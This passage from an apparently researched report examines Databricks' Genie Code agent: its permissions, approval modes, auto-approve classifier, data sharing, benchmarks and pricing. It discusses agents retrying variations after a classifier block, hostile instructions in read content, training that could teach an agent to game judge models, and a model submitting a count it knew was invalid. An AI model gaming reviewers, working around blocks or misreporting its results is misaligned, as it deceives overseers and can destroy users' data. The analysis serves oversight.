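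Permissions don't stop the agent from taking a harmful action that the user is allowed to take. Suppose the bakery's engineer owns three tables: `sales_2024_test`, `sales_2024_copy` and `sales_2024`, which is the only full record of that year's sales. She asks Genie Code to "clear out the old 2024 tables". As their owner, she may drop (delete) all three, so Unity Catalog would let the agent do the same. If it did, the bakery would lose a year of sales records.

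People often have more permissions than they need but do no harm with them because they don't know about them. An agent that searches a whole workspace is more likely to find a table its user has forgotten. On August 3, 2026, Databricks simplified the rules for a powerful permission called MANAGE. The change activated some grants that previously had no effect, giving users and their agents the same additional access. Databricks advised customers to review these grants.

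Customers can reduce that reach with separate INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE permissions, which Databricks released in beta in August. The older MODIFY permission covers all three and also lets a user change a table's structure. If the engineer only needs to add receipts to a table, the bakery can give her INSERT alone, so her agent can't delete last year's receipts. This works only for tables she doesn't own.

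Role-based access, which became generally available the same month, lets a user take on a role and work with only that role's permissions. The engineer could switch to a read-only role before asking Genie Code to investigate a production fault. Since the agent has her permissions, it should then be unable to change anything.

Another beta feature can give an agent less access than its user has. A company can hide certain columns or rows from an agent reading data on someone's behalf, while that person can still see them when querying the table directly. Databricks describes this feature for agents that connect through a registered outside application, so it may not cover Genie Code.

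### Who approves each action

When Genie Code wants to use a tool, such as running code or editing a notebook, either the user or an AI classifier decides. Databricks documents these choices:

| Choice | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or Skip | One action | The user |
| Ask every time | The current chat | The user, at each action |
| Allow in current chat | One tool, for the rest of the chat | The user, once |
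| Always allow | One tool, in every chat | The user, once |
| Auto-approve | All tools, for the rest of the chat | The classifier |

Users can also choose a default for future chats, either "Ask first" or "Auto-approve".

"Always allow" applies to a tool, not to a particular action. If the engineer chooses it when Genie Code asks to run code that counts yesterday's receipts, Genie Code could later run code that deletes them without asking her, because both actions use the same tool. Databricks mentions the classifier only in connection with auto-approve, so "Always allow" may offer less protection than auto-approve does. If the engineer later switches her default to "Ask first", her earlier exceptions for individual tools still apply.

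### What auto-approve allows and blocks

The classifier compares each proposed action with what the user asked for. It approves actions that are needed for the request and that affect things the user owns or has mentioned, such as read-only queries, edits to the user's notebooks, writes to their tables, and runs of jobs they have mentioned. It should block actions that go beyond the request.

The following cases could arise in the bakery engineer's work. A schema (fourth row) is a named group of tables, and dropping one with CASCADE also drops everything inside it.

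| Request | Proposed action | Permissions | Auto-approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Show 2024 sales by shop" | Query `sales_2024` | Allow | Should approve |
| "Drop `sales_2024_test`" | Drop that table | Allow | Should approve |
| "Drop `sales_2024_test`" | Also drop `sales_2024` | Allow | Should block |
| "Drop the empty schema `old_tests`" | Drop it with CASCADE | Allow | Should block |
| "Show staff salaries" | Query a payroll table she can't read | Refuse | Makes no difference |

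The second and third rows contain the same kind of action on tables with the same owner, but the user's instructions differ. By naming `sales_2024_test`, the engineer has already decided to delete it, and a prompt would only make her repeat that decision. She never mentioned `sales_2024`, so the classifier has no evidence that she wants it deleted. Databricks states that auto-approve does not hold back an action just because it is destructive.

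The name in a request is good evidence of what the engineer asked for, but she may have asked for the wrong thing. If she types `sales_2024` when she means `sales_2024_test`, the classifier should approve the drop, whereas a request for confirmation would give her a second chance to notice the mistake.

Her original request, to clear out the old 2024 tables, is harder to classify. It describes a group of tables without naming any, and Databricks' examples don't show whether the real sales table belongs to that group. It would be safest for Genie Code to list the tables and ask.

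Ownership is also a weak sign that a table is safe to change. The engineer built the nightly pipeline, so she may well own the totals table behind the managers' dashboard. Auto-approve can let Genie Code write to that table during a task she requested, even though other people depend on it.

The classifier is also meant to block production deployments, changes to permissions or stored passwords, calls that send data to third parties, and force pushes, which can overwrite colleagues' code. Databricks introduces these as actions that go beyond the request, and doesn't make clear what happens when the user asks for one directly. Its example of a job task posts an error summary to Slack under auto-approve, so a clear request is probably enough to allow such actions in at least some cases.

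An action can be correctly judged in scope and still be wrong. Suppose the engineer asks Genie Code to delete duplicate receipts, and it treats any two sales of the same bread at the same shop in the same minute as duplicates. The deletion should pass the scope check because it is in the table she is working on and does what she asked for, but the bakery would lose records of genuine sales.

### When the classifier is wrong

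Databricks warns that the classifier can approve unsafe actions and block safe ones. A wrong approval can destroy data. When the classifier blocks a safe action, Genie Code receives the reason and tries something else, so the block usually just causes a delay. In an overnight job, however, it may leave the work unfinished because nobody is there to help.

Making a classifier stricter normally reduces wrong approvals and increases wrong blocks. Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones lets 2 harmful actions through and blocks about 100 safe ones. A stricter version might catch 95% and wrongly block 3%, letting 1 harmful action through but blocking about 300 safe ones. Users who face that many needless blocks may be tempted to give the tool a standing approval.

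Retries can add to the risk, because an agent may propose a variation on an action after a classifier blocks it. If the classifier has a 10% chance of approving each of three variations on a harmful action, and its decisions are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 27% (1 − 0.9³). In practice the decisions are related, and a narrower second attempt is often safer than the first.

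These numbers are invented, because Databricks' documentation gives no error rates for the classifier. Databricks says it tested its AI features with thousands of simulated user interactions to check the protections against harmful content, insecure code and similar problems. It gives no results and doesn't list destructive changes to data among the things it tested for.

### How auto-approve became the default

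In March 2026, Genie Code still asked users to confirm plans and to approve code before running it. Microsoft mentioned guardrails against dangerous actions in its documentation from that month, but advised people to use the agent only with code and data they trusted.

Databricks added auto-approve as an option on June 4, 2026, according to its *June 2026* (2026) release notes. At the time, the company recommended keeping it off for production data and shared resources. By early December 2026, auto-approve was the default for first-time Genie Code users.

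Databricks changed the default sometime between those dates. The change isn't in its release notes for June through September, so October or November is somewhat more likely, although the company could have made it without a note. People who chose a mode before the change may still have their old setting.

Databricks' description of the classifier changed as well. In June, Microsoft's notes on the same release described a classifier that blocks "risky" actions. Current documentation emphasizes whether an action matches the user's intent. The new wording may describe the same system more clearly, or the system itself may have changed. A user who remembers the June description might expect auto-approve to stop her from dropping a table she has named, but it should allow this because the action matches her intent.

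Users lost another control on June 29, when Databricks removed Chat mode. Anyone who wants an answer without any action now has to say so in the prompt, for example "don't run any code", and rely on the model to follow that instruction.

### Recommended, except where mistakes matter

Databricks makes auto-approve the default and labels it "Recommended" in the approval menu. In its documentation, it also calls the mode "a productivity feature, not a security boundary" and tells users to keep it off for production data, sensitive workspaces and shared resources where a wrong approval would matter.

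The two pieces of advice are compatible if an engineer uses auto-approve for experiments and turns it off for production. But the documented setting applies to one chat or to all of a user's chats, not to particular tables, so she has to remember to change it when she moves from a test table to the real one, perhaps halfway through a chat. Auto-approve is on by default for new users and applies to all their work unless they change the setting.

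In job tasks, users can't approve Genie Code's actions individually because auto-approve is always on. Databricks instead tells them to think carefully about which production data the prompt can reach. Only permissions can keep the agent away from a table, even if the prompt tells it to stay away, so the reliable way to follow this advice is to run the task under an identity with very few permissions.

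#### The case for letting a classifier decide

The main argument for auto-approve is that people stop paying close attention when they have to approve many small actions in a row. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a similar feature in its coding agent, calls this "approval fatigue".

A heavy user of Genie Code could tire of approving requests. The Bosch consultant mentioned earlier runs more than 15 chats a day. Without standing approvals, he would face about 125 requests a day if each chat took 8.3 tool calls, the average in Databricks' 401-task test. Chats running in the background would also pause until he responded.

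Suppose an engineer catches 95% of harmful actions when she reads the requests properly, but she reads only a quarter of the requests that way. She catches about 24% of harmful actions overall. To match a classifier that catches 80%, she would have to read about 84% of the requests properly.

Hightower (2026), in *Claude Code*, makes this argument about Anthropic's product, where auto mode also became the default. He says auto mode is a lot safer than having developers approve edits, and gives the example of an eight-line command that the developer can't decipher. The evidence, which he attributes to Anthropic, concerns a different classifier and mostly a different kind of work, so it supports the general idea more than Databricks' version. Hightower also warns in his headline that "The Classifier Is Not a Policy", which is close to Databricks' own warning.

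#### The case against

Mistakes with data can be harder to reverse than mistakes with code. Programmers can usually return to an earlier version of their code. But if a wrong total in a bakery's sales table changes the flour order before anyone notices, restoring the table doesn't undo the order.

Databricks provides some protection that doesn't depend on the classifier. By default, customers can recover a dropped managed table (one whose files Databricks manages) for seven days. They can extend this period to 30 days, or set it to zero to save storage costs. If nobody opens `sales_2024` until the annual accounts, even 30 days may be too short. Recovery also doesn't help when the table still exists but contains wrong values. In September, Databricks changed another default so that deleting a pipeline normally keeps its tables.

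The documents, tables or web pages an agent reads may contain hostile instructions, which is another reason to limit what the agent can access.

The case for auto-approve also depends on the alternative. Approval fatigue is a good argument against asking about every action, but not against asking about the few that could do serious damage. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a rival data agent whose "Default Approvals" mode applies the user's settings and singles out new or risky actions, while its automatic mode is still in preview. In the invented example of 10,000 actions, a person who saw only what the first classifier flagged would read 118 requests, 18 of them harmful. Databricks also reserves human attention for the important step in Genie ZeroOps, where teams review and approve fixes.

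Auto-approve is a reasonable default for exploratory work on copies or test tables. For production tables, it is better to follow Databricks' warning than its default, by using "Ask first", removing old standing approvals, and revoking permissions the task doesn't need.

A company can also review what its agents have done. On November 5, Databricks (2026) released a beta feature that exports Genie Code's activity to a trace table. An administrator has to turn it on, and at first only the table's owner can query it. The record could help the bakery find out which action emptied a table, but it wouldn't prevent the loss.

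In its documentation and its release notes for June through September 2026, Databricks reports no incident in which Genie Code damaged or exposed a customer's data. This is weak evidence of safety, because companies seldom report such incidents in release notes and a customer that lost a table would have little reason to publicize the loss.

### What goes to the model providers

Genie Code has to send the user's request to a language model, along with the context it has gathered, such as code and table descriptions. When partner models are turned on, that context can include sample rows from tables and the output of notebook cells.

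For the bakery, this means a notebook cell listing ten wholesale customers with their addresses may go to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Code can reveal information too. For example, a query for a named employee's sick days contains the name even before it runs. Databricks recognized this problem elsewhere in its platform in August, when it began masking query text in its system logs by default.

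Unity Catalog permissions apply here as well, so the model receives only data that the user may see. These permissions don't determine whether the company may send that data to an outside provider, so the company has to check this separately. For example, a personnel manager may be allowed to read salaries even though her employer's contract or local law forbids sharing them with the provider.

#### Retention and access to chats

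Databricks says that its model partners don't store prompts or responses, even to monitor for abuse. It also says that it doesn't use customers' data, prompts or responses to train generative foundation models that it makes available to third parties. This doesn't rule out every use of the material for improvement, so a customer with strict requirements should check the contract.

Databricks keeps the chat history in the same place as the customer's other notebook content, even though the provider retains nothing. Users can see their own chats and share them with others, and administrators can open a chat if they have a direct link.

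Managers of a Genie Agent can read other users' messages but not their query results. Databricks doesn't mention a similar exception for shared Genie Code chats, so a user who shares one should assume the recipient can see any figures in it.

#### Regions and regulated data

Databricks controls where it processes customers' data by dividing the world into areas called Geos. A request's route depends on the region and on whether the customer allows processing outside its own Geo. Some customers may have to allow processing outside their Geo before they can turn on Genie Code. Availability has widened over time. In February 2026, for example, Microsoft announced support for partner-powered features in its Canadian, Brazilian and British regions.

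Companies can use the AI features with regulated data, such as medical records or card payments, if they turn on Databricks' compliance security profile and select the relevant standard. On May 25, 2026, Microsoft made Genie Code available by default in workspaces set up for HIPAA, the US law that protects health information.

#### Turning partner models off

Without partner models, Genie Code no longer sends sample rows or cell outputs, but it also can't work as an agent. Databricks says this reduced version has also been available in HIPAA workspaces since July 30.

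Turning partner models off removes most of the approval problem along with the data exposure, but it also removes the main reason to use the product. Customers who want this setup will find it easier to arrange early, while they can still do so without going through Databricks' account team.

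## How well Genie Code performs

In 2026, Databricks published three comparisons between its data agents and general coding agents, apart from the small June test of Genie discussed earlier. The March and July tests covered Genie Code, and the May test covered Genie. Each time, Databricks chose the tasks, ran the agents and withheld the competitors' names. The July test is by far the best documented and produced the smallest lead.

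### The launch test

In its March press release, Databricks wrote that Genie Code had "more than doubled the success rate of leading coding agents" on real-world data science tasks, from 32.1% to 77.1%. *Databricks*, a news article from the next day (Chowdhry, 2026), attributes the 32.1% to a single coding agent, although the plural in the press release suggests several. That agent was equipped with Databricks MCP servers, which let it reach the platform's data. Without them, the test would mostly have measured which agent had access to the data.

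The press release doesn't give the number of tasks, any examples or the grading method. If each task counted simply as a success or a failure, the smallest number of tasks that fits both percentages is 109, with 84 successes for Genie Code and 35 for the competitor. With 109 separate tasks, the margin of error on the 45-point lead would be about 12 points either way, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The margin would be wider if Databricks ran a smaller set of tasks several times, but probably not by enough to erase the lead.

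The grading could matter much more. If a task asks for a model that predicts which of the bakery's wholesale customers will cancel, a grader might check only the predictions, or might also require the agent to log its experiments in MLflow and register the model in Unity Catalog. Genie Code is built to take those extra steps, which a general agent may skip unless asked. Either standard is reasonable, but they could produce very different leads for Genie Code.

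In June, Powell and colleagues repeated that Genie Code finishes data science tasks "far more often than a generic coding agent", without new figures.

### The May test of Genie

In the second comparison, which used an internal set of data analysis tasks, a leading coding agent scored 32% and Genie scored over 90%. Databricks did not publish the number of tasks, the grading method or Genie's exact score, and did not say whether the coding agent had MCP servers this time.

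Genie also had an advantage that the coding agent probably lacked, because Databricks used the benchmark to compare versions of Genie with different search methods, models and numbers of attempts. Databricks doesn't mention setting some questions aside for a final test, so the best version's score may be partly luck.

Outside researchers have also tested Genie, with less favorable results. *AgentFuel* is a tool that generates test questions about time series, which are records ordered by time, such as sensor readings. *Generating Expressive and Customizable Evals for Timeseries Data Analysis Agents with AgentFuel* (2026) reports a test of Genie, Snowflake's Cortex and other agents on data from online shops, sensors and mobile networks. The agents scored 73% on simple questions that add up or average values. They scored around 10% on questions about particular incidents or about things whose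 state changes over time. At the bakery, "how many loaves did we sell in May?" would be the first kind of question, and "how many cafés cancelled within a week of a late delivery?" would be the second.

These figures describe the agents as a group, so Genie's own score could be higher or lower. The test dates from March, and Databricks may have improved Genie by May. But a drop from 73% to around 10% within one test is a good reason to ask what kinds of questions were used to get a score of over 90%.

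### The July test

On July 23, Databricks published a much larger comparison, based on 401 self-contained tasks from its own use of Genie Code. Some required the agent to find the right tables or notebooks. Others involved writing, changing, debugging or explaining code, or looking up exact numbers.

The evaluation compared Genie Code with three widely used coding agents from major AI labs. Each agent ran in its own harness, the software that supplies a language model's context and carries out its tool calls. The competitors used the latest models from leading labs and connected to Databricks through MCP. Every agent had 20 minutes per task, and running out of time counted as a failure. An independent judge decided whether each answer was correct and useful.

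The first two columns of figures below come from Databricks. The last column is the mean cost divided by the accuracy, which gives the cost per successful task, including the money spent on failed tasks.

| Agent | Accuracy | Mean cost per task | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Code | 76.6% | $0.55 | $0.72 |
| Coding Agent 1 | 72.1% | $1.09 | $1.51 |
| Coding Agent 2 | 55.9% | $0.91 | $1.63 |
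| Coding Agent 3 | 56.1% | $1.16 | $2.07 |

#### Is the 4.5-point lead real?

Genie Code's score corresponds to 307 correct answers and Coding Agent 1's to 289, a difference of 18 tasks. If each agent had worked on its own random sample of 401 tasks, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.766 × 0.234 / 401 + 0.721 × 0.279 / 401) ≈ 0.060,

or 6 points either way. The true lead could then lie anywhere between −1.5 and 10.5 points, so Coding Agent 1 could even be slightly better.

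But the agents worked on the same tasks, which allows a more precise, paired comparison. This comparison depends on how many tasks only one agent solved, because tasks that both solved or both failed don't help to separate them.

If 60 tasks were solved by just one of the two agents, Genie Code must have solved 39 of them and Coding Agent 1 the other 21 to give the difference of 18. The interval for Genie Code's lead would then run from 0.7 to 8.2 points, so the lead would probably be real. With 120 such tasks, split 69 to 51, the interval would run from −0.8 to 9.8 points, and the lead could still be luck. The interval starts to include zero at about 84 such tasks, or a fifth of the total.

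If the two agents' successes were unrelated, one would succeed and the other fail on about 153 tasks. The real number is probably lower because the same tasks are usually hard for different agents, but this can't be confirmed unless Databricks publishes the results for each task. The leads of over 20 points against Coding Agents 2 and 3 are far too large to be luck, even with the simpler calculation.

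#### The difference in cost

Genie Code's cost advantage over Coding Agent 1 is better established than its accuracy lead. The whole test cost about $221 with Genie Code and $437 with Coding Agent 1. The most expensive single task that Databricks mentions cost $9.49, so a few extreme tasks can't account for the gap. Genie Code's median task cost $0.34 and its most expensive cost $3.87. Only 16% of its tasks cost more than a dollar, compared with 33% to 40% for the other agents. These amounts are estimates of what a user would pay, and Databricks considers them more informative as ratios than as prices.

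Databricks attributes the difference mainly to Genie Code's search. For every agent, the expensive runs were mostly on tasks where the request didn't name the table or notebook.

Databricks also ran the same model with the same thinking effort in different harnesses on its own software code. The cost per task differed by more than a factor of two in some cases, with no difference in quality. The cheaper harness, Pi, sent the model about a third as much context on each turn. Some of Genie Code's savings may likewise come from sending less text, which a competitor could copy without knowing anything about the company's data.

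For most users, errors matter more than the price per task. Genie Code saves 54 cents per task over Coding Agent 1, which is about half a minute's pay for an analyst who earns $60 an hour. Checking an answer can easily take longer than that, and Genie Code still failed on almost a quarter of the tasks.

#### How fair was the test?

The tasks came from people who were already using Genie Code. Users stop asking an agent for things it does badly, so the set may include too few of those tasks. Still, invented puzzles would be less useful to a buyer for judging everyday work. The 76.6% is probably a fair estimate of how well Genie Code serves Databricks' own staff. A company with undocumented tables and conflicting definitions of revenue should expect a lower figure.

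Memory is a more serious problem. Genie Code had access to its persistent memory of the tables and business logic that users rely on. If some of that memory came from the same sessions as the tasks, it may have indicated where to find the answers. The notebooks from those sessions may also still have been in the workspace, where an agent with good search could find a finished solution. Databricks doesn't describe any steps to prevent either problem.

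Memory is part of the product, and a customer who has used Genie Code for months would also benefit from it, but a new customer wouldn't. Testing on tasks that arose after Databricks froze the memory would give a cleaner result.

The time limit hurt Coding Agents 2 and 3 most. Databricks says timeouts were a major reason for their low scores, but doesn't say how many there were. Coding Agent 2 failed 177 tasks and would have needed 83 more correct answers to match Genie Code. Nearly half of its failures would have to be timeouts that it could have solved with more time, which seems unlikely. Coding Agent 1 would have needed to turn only 18 of its 112 failures into successes, which is more plausible. Counting a timeout as a failure is still reasonable, because few people want to wait more than 20 minutes for a number, and running a query with no time limit on a huge table also costs money.

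Databricks calls the judge independent but doesn't say whether it was a person or a language model, or what it was independent of. Random mistakes by the judge would normally make the gap between two agents look smaller, but a preference for one agent's style could create a gap, particularly since what counts as "useful" can depend on taste.

Some of Databricks' choices favored the competitors. It gave them MCP and recent models, and it turned off the Genie Ontology, a feature that might have raised Genie Code's score. But because Databricks didn't name the competitors, nobody outside the company can check their settings or repeat the test with newer versions.

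### Why the lead fell from 45 points to 4.5

General coding agents came much closer to Genie Code in the July test than in the March one. They may well have improved a lot, since the July competitors ran on newer models. But the two tests used different tasks, and that difference alone could have narrowed the gap.

Genie Code's lead over a competitor can depend on the mix of tasks in a test, even if neither agent improves. In an invented example, Genie Code succeeds on 75% of tasks where the agent has to find the data itself, and its competitor succeeds on 30%. Both succeed on 77% of all other tasks. Genie Code leads by 45 points on a test made up entirely of the first kind of task. If only one task in ten is of that kind, Genie Code scores 76.8% and the competitor 72.3%, a lead of 4.5 points.

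The number of competitors also rose, from one in March to three in July. Genie Code's July lead was 4.5 points over the best of the three and about 15 points over their average. Databricks would have to run current agents on the March tasks to find out how much the competitors have gained.

### Public benchmarks and independent tests

Several groups published open benchmarks for data agents in 2026, but none of them tested Genie Code. Stancil, the founder of the analytics company Mode, created ADE-bench, an open test of data engineering and analysis, with support from dbt Labs. Stancil's *Building a better data agent benchmark* gives a practical reason for leaving out agents like Genie Code. General coding agents usually run in a terminal, so a researcher can start one with a copy of the test files, but an agent that runs inside Databricks or Snowflake needs an account, data and a good deal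 of setup.

A fair test is also hard to design. Sandbox benchmarks leave out a company's documents, past queries and definitions, and vendors compete largely on how well their agents use this material. Stancil suggests that a few sponsor companies could regularly test new agents on their private data. But he warns that these internal tests are harder to trust, especially if the company running them sells an agent. He also wants to make it easier for companies to run and share their own tests, and hopes ADE-bench can be a start.

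#### Right method, wrong quantity

Current models still fail many data tasks in the open benchmarks. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tests models on data from a simulated food delivery company in New York, with 81 million orders and 235 tables. The researchers work for TextQL, which makes data agents. Because the simulator generated the data, the grader can check answers against facts that real companies never learn, such as which couriers stole food without getting caught. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored at least 95 points out of 100 on only 34.8% of the 210 tasks.

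Many failed attempts used sound methods to measure the wrong quantity. In one task, the agent had to count how often the couriers' app reported its location. For idle couriers, the app sent a report every half hour, but the warehouse stored only one an hour. Every monthly count was wrong in 46 of the 47 completed runs. In one of those 46, GPT-6 Astra identified the gap and wrote that its count didn't establish the true number, but still submitted the count.

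In another task, the agent had to decide where to cut $9.6 million from the courier bonus budget. GPT-6 Astra did a careful statistical analysis and cut the bonuses that produced the fewest extra working hours. But the company paid bonuses to avoid having to offer higher rates at busy times, and the plan lost $86,281 in the simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the purpose of the bonuses and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. When the researchers explained this purpose in the prompt and mentioned that the company had randomly withheld some bonuses, the average score across all models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7.

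This result supports Databricks' argument that data agents need business context. It also shows that a little context can be enough, since a sentence or two in the prompt accounted for most of the difference. Users can add that much to a prompt for any agent.

Argo-Bench can't show how well an agent copes with outdated or contradictory tables, because Tomitsuka and colleagues kept the warehouse clean so that every task has one right answer. Their consultants said this lack of clutter was the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Genie Code's search for trusted sources would therefore help it less on Argo-Bench than in a real company.

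#### Finding the data or using it

In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), Ma, Shankar and colleagues, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, studied where agents go wrong. They tested three agents on 104 questions that each required combining several databases. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, answered 57% of them correctly on an average attempt.

The researchers used a language model to sort the wrong answers by cause. Incorrect implementation accounted for 57%, an incorrect plan for 31%, and the wrong choice of data for 11%. In one implementation error, an agent searched patient records for the word "MALE", which also matched every "FEMALE". The shares are approximate, because a person who checked 30 of the classifications fully agreed with 20. But a second model also ranked the wrong choice of data well below the other two causes.

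This finding and Databricks' claim that general agents fail mainly because of their search can both be true. Most of the Berkeley datasets have fewer than ten tables, so finding the right one is much easier than in a workspace with hundreds of thousands. The Berkeley results suggest that better search would still leave many errors in planning and calculation. Genie Code's own failures in July may include plenty of these errors, but Databricks hasn't published a breakdown of those failures.

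*CODA-BENCH* (2026) comes closer to Databricks' problem because the agent must first find the useful files among large amounts of related but unsorted data. Most earlier benchmarks give the agent only the files it needs. The paper tests Claude Code and Codex, among others.

*DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 pipeline tasks built from production code at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Experts introduced mistakes into the correct programs and made sure that the test data and grading scripts could distinguish the faulty versions from the correct ones. The best of 16 models scored 74.9 out of 100, and different models led on different database systems. This score is not directly comparable to Genie Code's 76.6%, because it includes partial credit and marks for good working habits, such as checking the output. All 16 models also ran in the same harness,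 so a finished product like Genie Code could not be tested this way.

Benchmark grading needs to be checked as carefully as the agents themselves. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a well-known test of writing SQL, the best score has risen from 23.8% to 96.7%. But Tomitsuka and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 62.8% of the test's published reference queries, so the top score doesn't establish near-perfect accuracy. Nobody outside Databricks can audit the answers to the company's 401 tasks.

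#### Each vendor wins its own test

Databricks' competitors also come first in the comparisons they publish, and the two described here do not include Genie Code. In April 2026, Paradime reported that its agent DinoAI solved 38 of 43 tasks on ADE-bench, ahead of Snowflake's Cortex Code with 28 and Claude Code with 17. Snowflake's agent CoCo came first on data-eng-bench, an open set of 103 pipeline tasks that Snowflake developed with Bespoke Labs.

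Snowflake's comparison, unlike Databricks', ran the same model in different harnesses. With Anthropic's Opus 5, CoCo solved 73.8% of the tasks and Claude Code 69.6%, and Claude Code cost 3.9 times as much. With the smaller Sonnet 5, both solved 56.6%, and Claude Code cost 2.3 times as much. The agent built for a particular data platform was thus much cheaper but little or no more accurate, which resembles Genie Code's result against Coding Agent 1. The two vendors used different tasks and got similar results, which makes the pattern more believable than either test alone, although both had the same interest in finding it.

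Snowflake also measured consistency. CoCo with Opus 5 solved 73.8% of the tasks on an average attempt but only 64.1% on all three attempts. Consistency matters for scheduled work, where the same prompt runs every night. Databricks reports a single accuracy figure for each agent and doesn't report how often Genie Code repeats a success.

In a note on Snowflake's agent, the analyst firm HFS Research writes that vendors' own scores tend to be higher than those others get when they repeat the tests. It adds that general agents reach Snowflake's data through external connectors, while Snowflake's agent works inside the platform. The firm calls this a different test condition, "not merely a capability gap". The same difference exists between Genie Code and agents that reach Databricks through MCP.

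Some users have run small trials of Genie Code. Norberg gave it instructions and skills, then had it build a whole project, from collecting live movie data to a finished dashboard, without writing any code himself. In *Genie Code Built the Pipeline. Here's What the Code Review Found*, gnakan ran a code review on a pipeline the agent had written. Trials like these can uncover specific faults, but one project isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

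A company can compare Genie Code with a general agent on its own data by giving both 50 or 100 questions that its analysts have already answered. Stancil's experience with ADE-bench suggests including questions that require inspecting the data and requests that are vague. Agents often found mistakes in code but had more trouble when they had to inspect the data, for instance to find a bad value that broke a join. They also did worse with vague requests. When told only that something was broken, they often found the fault but also changed other things.

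### How Quotient AI diagnoses failures

Databricks bought the startup Quotient AI on the day of the launch. Quotient AI makes software for finding out why an agent failed, which a success rate doesn't show. Its founders previously led work on the quality of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

Chen, Tang and Zaharia explain in *Databricks acquires Quotient AI to power AI agent evaluations* that the software analyzes full traces from agents in use. A trace records an agent's steps on a task, including its tool calls and their results. The software looks for hallucinations, reasoning failures and incorrect tool use.

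Suppose an analyst at the bakery asks how much the Leeds shop sold last May, and the agent leaves this trace:

1. It searches for tables about takings.
2. It opens an old copy of the sales table.
3. It adds up the sales for May.
4. The result is zero, because the copy ends in December 2024.
5. It tells the analyst that Leeds sold nothing in May.

Grading only the answer would record one failure. Diagnosing the trace would reveal the wrong table in step 2 and perhaps also the missing check after step 4, since a busy shop rarely sells nothing for a month. Better search would help with the first fault, and an instruction to question implausible results would help with the second.

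Quotient uses specially trained models for this work. Hanlin Tang of Databricks told SiliconANGLE that the startup trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results so that it is more likely to repeat them. The models can review an agent's activity and identify a wrong tool call.

The software then groups similar failures. If the agent used an outdated copy of a table in 40 traces, those traces can become a set of test questions about choosing the current one. Databricks could run this set before each new release to check that the fault hasn't returned. The diagnoses can also be used to train the agent, by giving it a higher reward when it picks the current table.

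Like the judge models described earlier, Quotient's models usually don't have access to the right answer. Training on their judgments could also teach the agent to earn higher scores from them without becoming more accurate. For example, it might add a row count to every answer, even when the count couldn't reveal an error. Chen and colleagues don't report how often Quotient's diagnoses are correct.

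In March, Databricks planned to build Quotient's continuous monitoring directly into Genie Code, according to heise online. Powell and colleagues do not mention Quotient in their June overview of new features. Databricks does not mention it in the July comparison either, and credits Genie Code's results to search, memory and an understanding of business context. Genie Code may already use Quotient's technology, but Databricks has not published a measurement of Genie Code with and without that technology.

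It is also unclear whose traces Genie Code would learn from. Databricks' own staff produce many, but the mistakes that matter most to a customer happen in that customer's workspace, and Databricks has promised to limit how it uses customers' prompts and responses for training. Each customer could keep its own test questions and corrections private, but someone there would still have to know which answers were wrong.

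## Price, adoption and competing products

Databricks has charged for Genie Code since July 8, 2026, according to its *Manage budgets and cost controls for Genie*. Each user gets 150 free DBUs (Databricks units, the company's measure of usage) a month and pays for anything beyond that. The price of a DBU depends on the kind of work and the region, and Microsoft sets the prices on Azure. For the language models behind Genie, Databricks values 150 DBUs at $10.50 in its US East region, or 7 cents each.

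Databricks takes 25% off paid use until January 31, 2027. According to its *Monitor and understand your Genie cost*, the company applies the discount by recording fewer DBUs, so 100 DBUs of paid use appear as 75. When the discount ends, a customer's recorded paid use will rise by a third even if its staff work as before. Free use counts at the full rate, so the free allowance covers the same amount of work with or without the discount.

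### How many tasks the allowance covers

The $10.50 monthly allowance covers about 19 tasks at $0.55 each, the average cost in Databricks' 401-task test. The median task cost $0.34, which would allow about 31 tasks, but the average is better for planning because it accounts for the occasional expensive task. One task in a hundred cost more than $2.72, and four of those would exceed the allowance.

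The figure of 19 is rough because Databricks estimated the costs from its own employees' tasks. A company with poorly documented tables may pay more because the agent has to search longer. Databricks also doesn't say whether its estimates include the discount. If they do, the average task costs $0.73 at the full rate, and the allowance covers only 14 tasks.

If $0.55 is the full rate, an engineer at the bakery who gives Genie Code 100 average tasks a month uses $55 worth. After the allowance and the discount, the bakery pays about $33, which rises to $44.50 in February. The Bosch consultant who has 15 chats a day would use up his allowance on the second day, even if each chat contained only one average task.

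Service principals, the accounts that automated software uses, get no free allowance. An average task run nightly under one would cost about $12 a month with the discount, which is a small price for running an unattended agent under an account with very few permissions.

Genie One and Genie Agents are free for people, but not for service principals, until January 31. Databricks says this use doesn't count toward the allowance during the promotion, which suggests that it will afterward. An analyst who uses both Genie One and Genie Code could then use up the allowance sooner.

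#### The separate charge for computing

The allowance covers only the language models. Databricks charges separately for the computing that runs the agent's queries, which can easily cost more. A medium-sized serverless SQL warehouse, a computing service for queries, uses 24 DBUs an hour, according to a 2025 copy of Databricks' *Serverless DBU consumption by SKU*. These DBUs are much more expensive than Genie's, and typically cost about $0.70 each on Amazon's cloud, according to Espresso AI's *Databricks DBU Rates by Cloud*.

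At those rates, the warehouse costs $16.80 an hour, so running it for two minutes costs about as much as the models do for an average Genie Code task. The $0.55 average probably excludes the warehouse charge, because Databricks attributes the cost differences between agents to the number of turns and tokens. If the agent writes a query that needlessly reads every sale since the bakery opened, the extra computing could cost far more than the conversation that produced the query.

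### Why long chats cost more

Because Genie Code sends the model the chat so far on every turn, the cost grows faster than the chat itself. If every turn adds *c* tokens, the first turn sends *c*, the second 2*c* and the third 3*c*. Over *n* turns, the total is

*c* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a 20-turn chat sends 420,000 tokens in total, while four separate five-turn chats send 120,000. A single request can take many turns, because each tool call normally leads to another turn. At Genie Code's average of 8.3 tool calls per task, a user may reach 20 turns by the second or third request.

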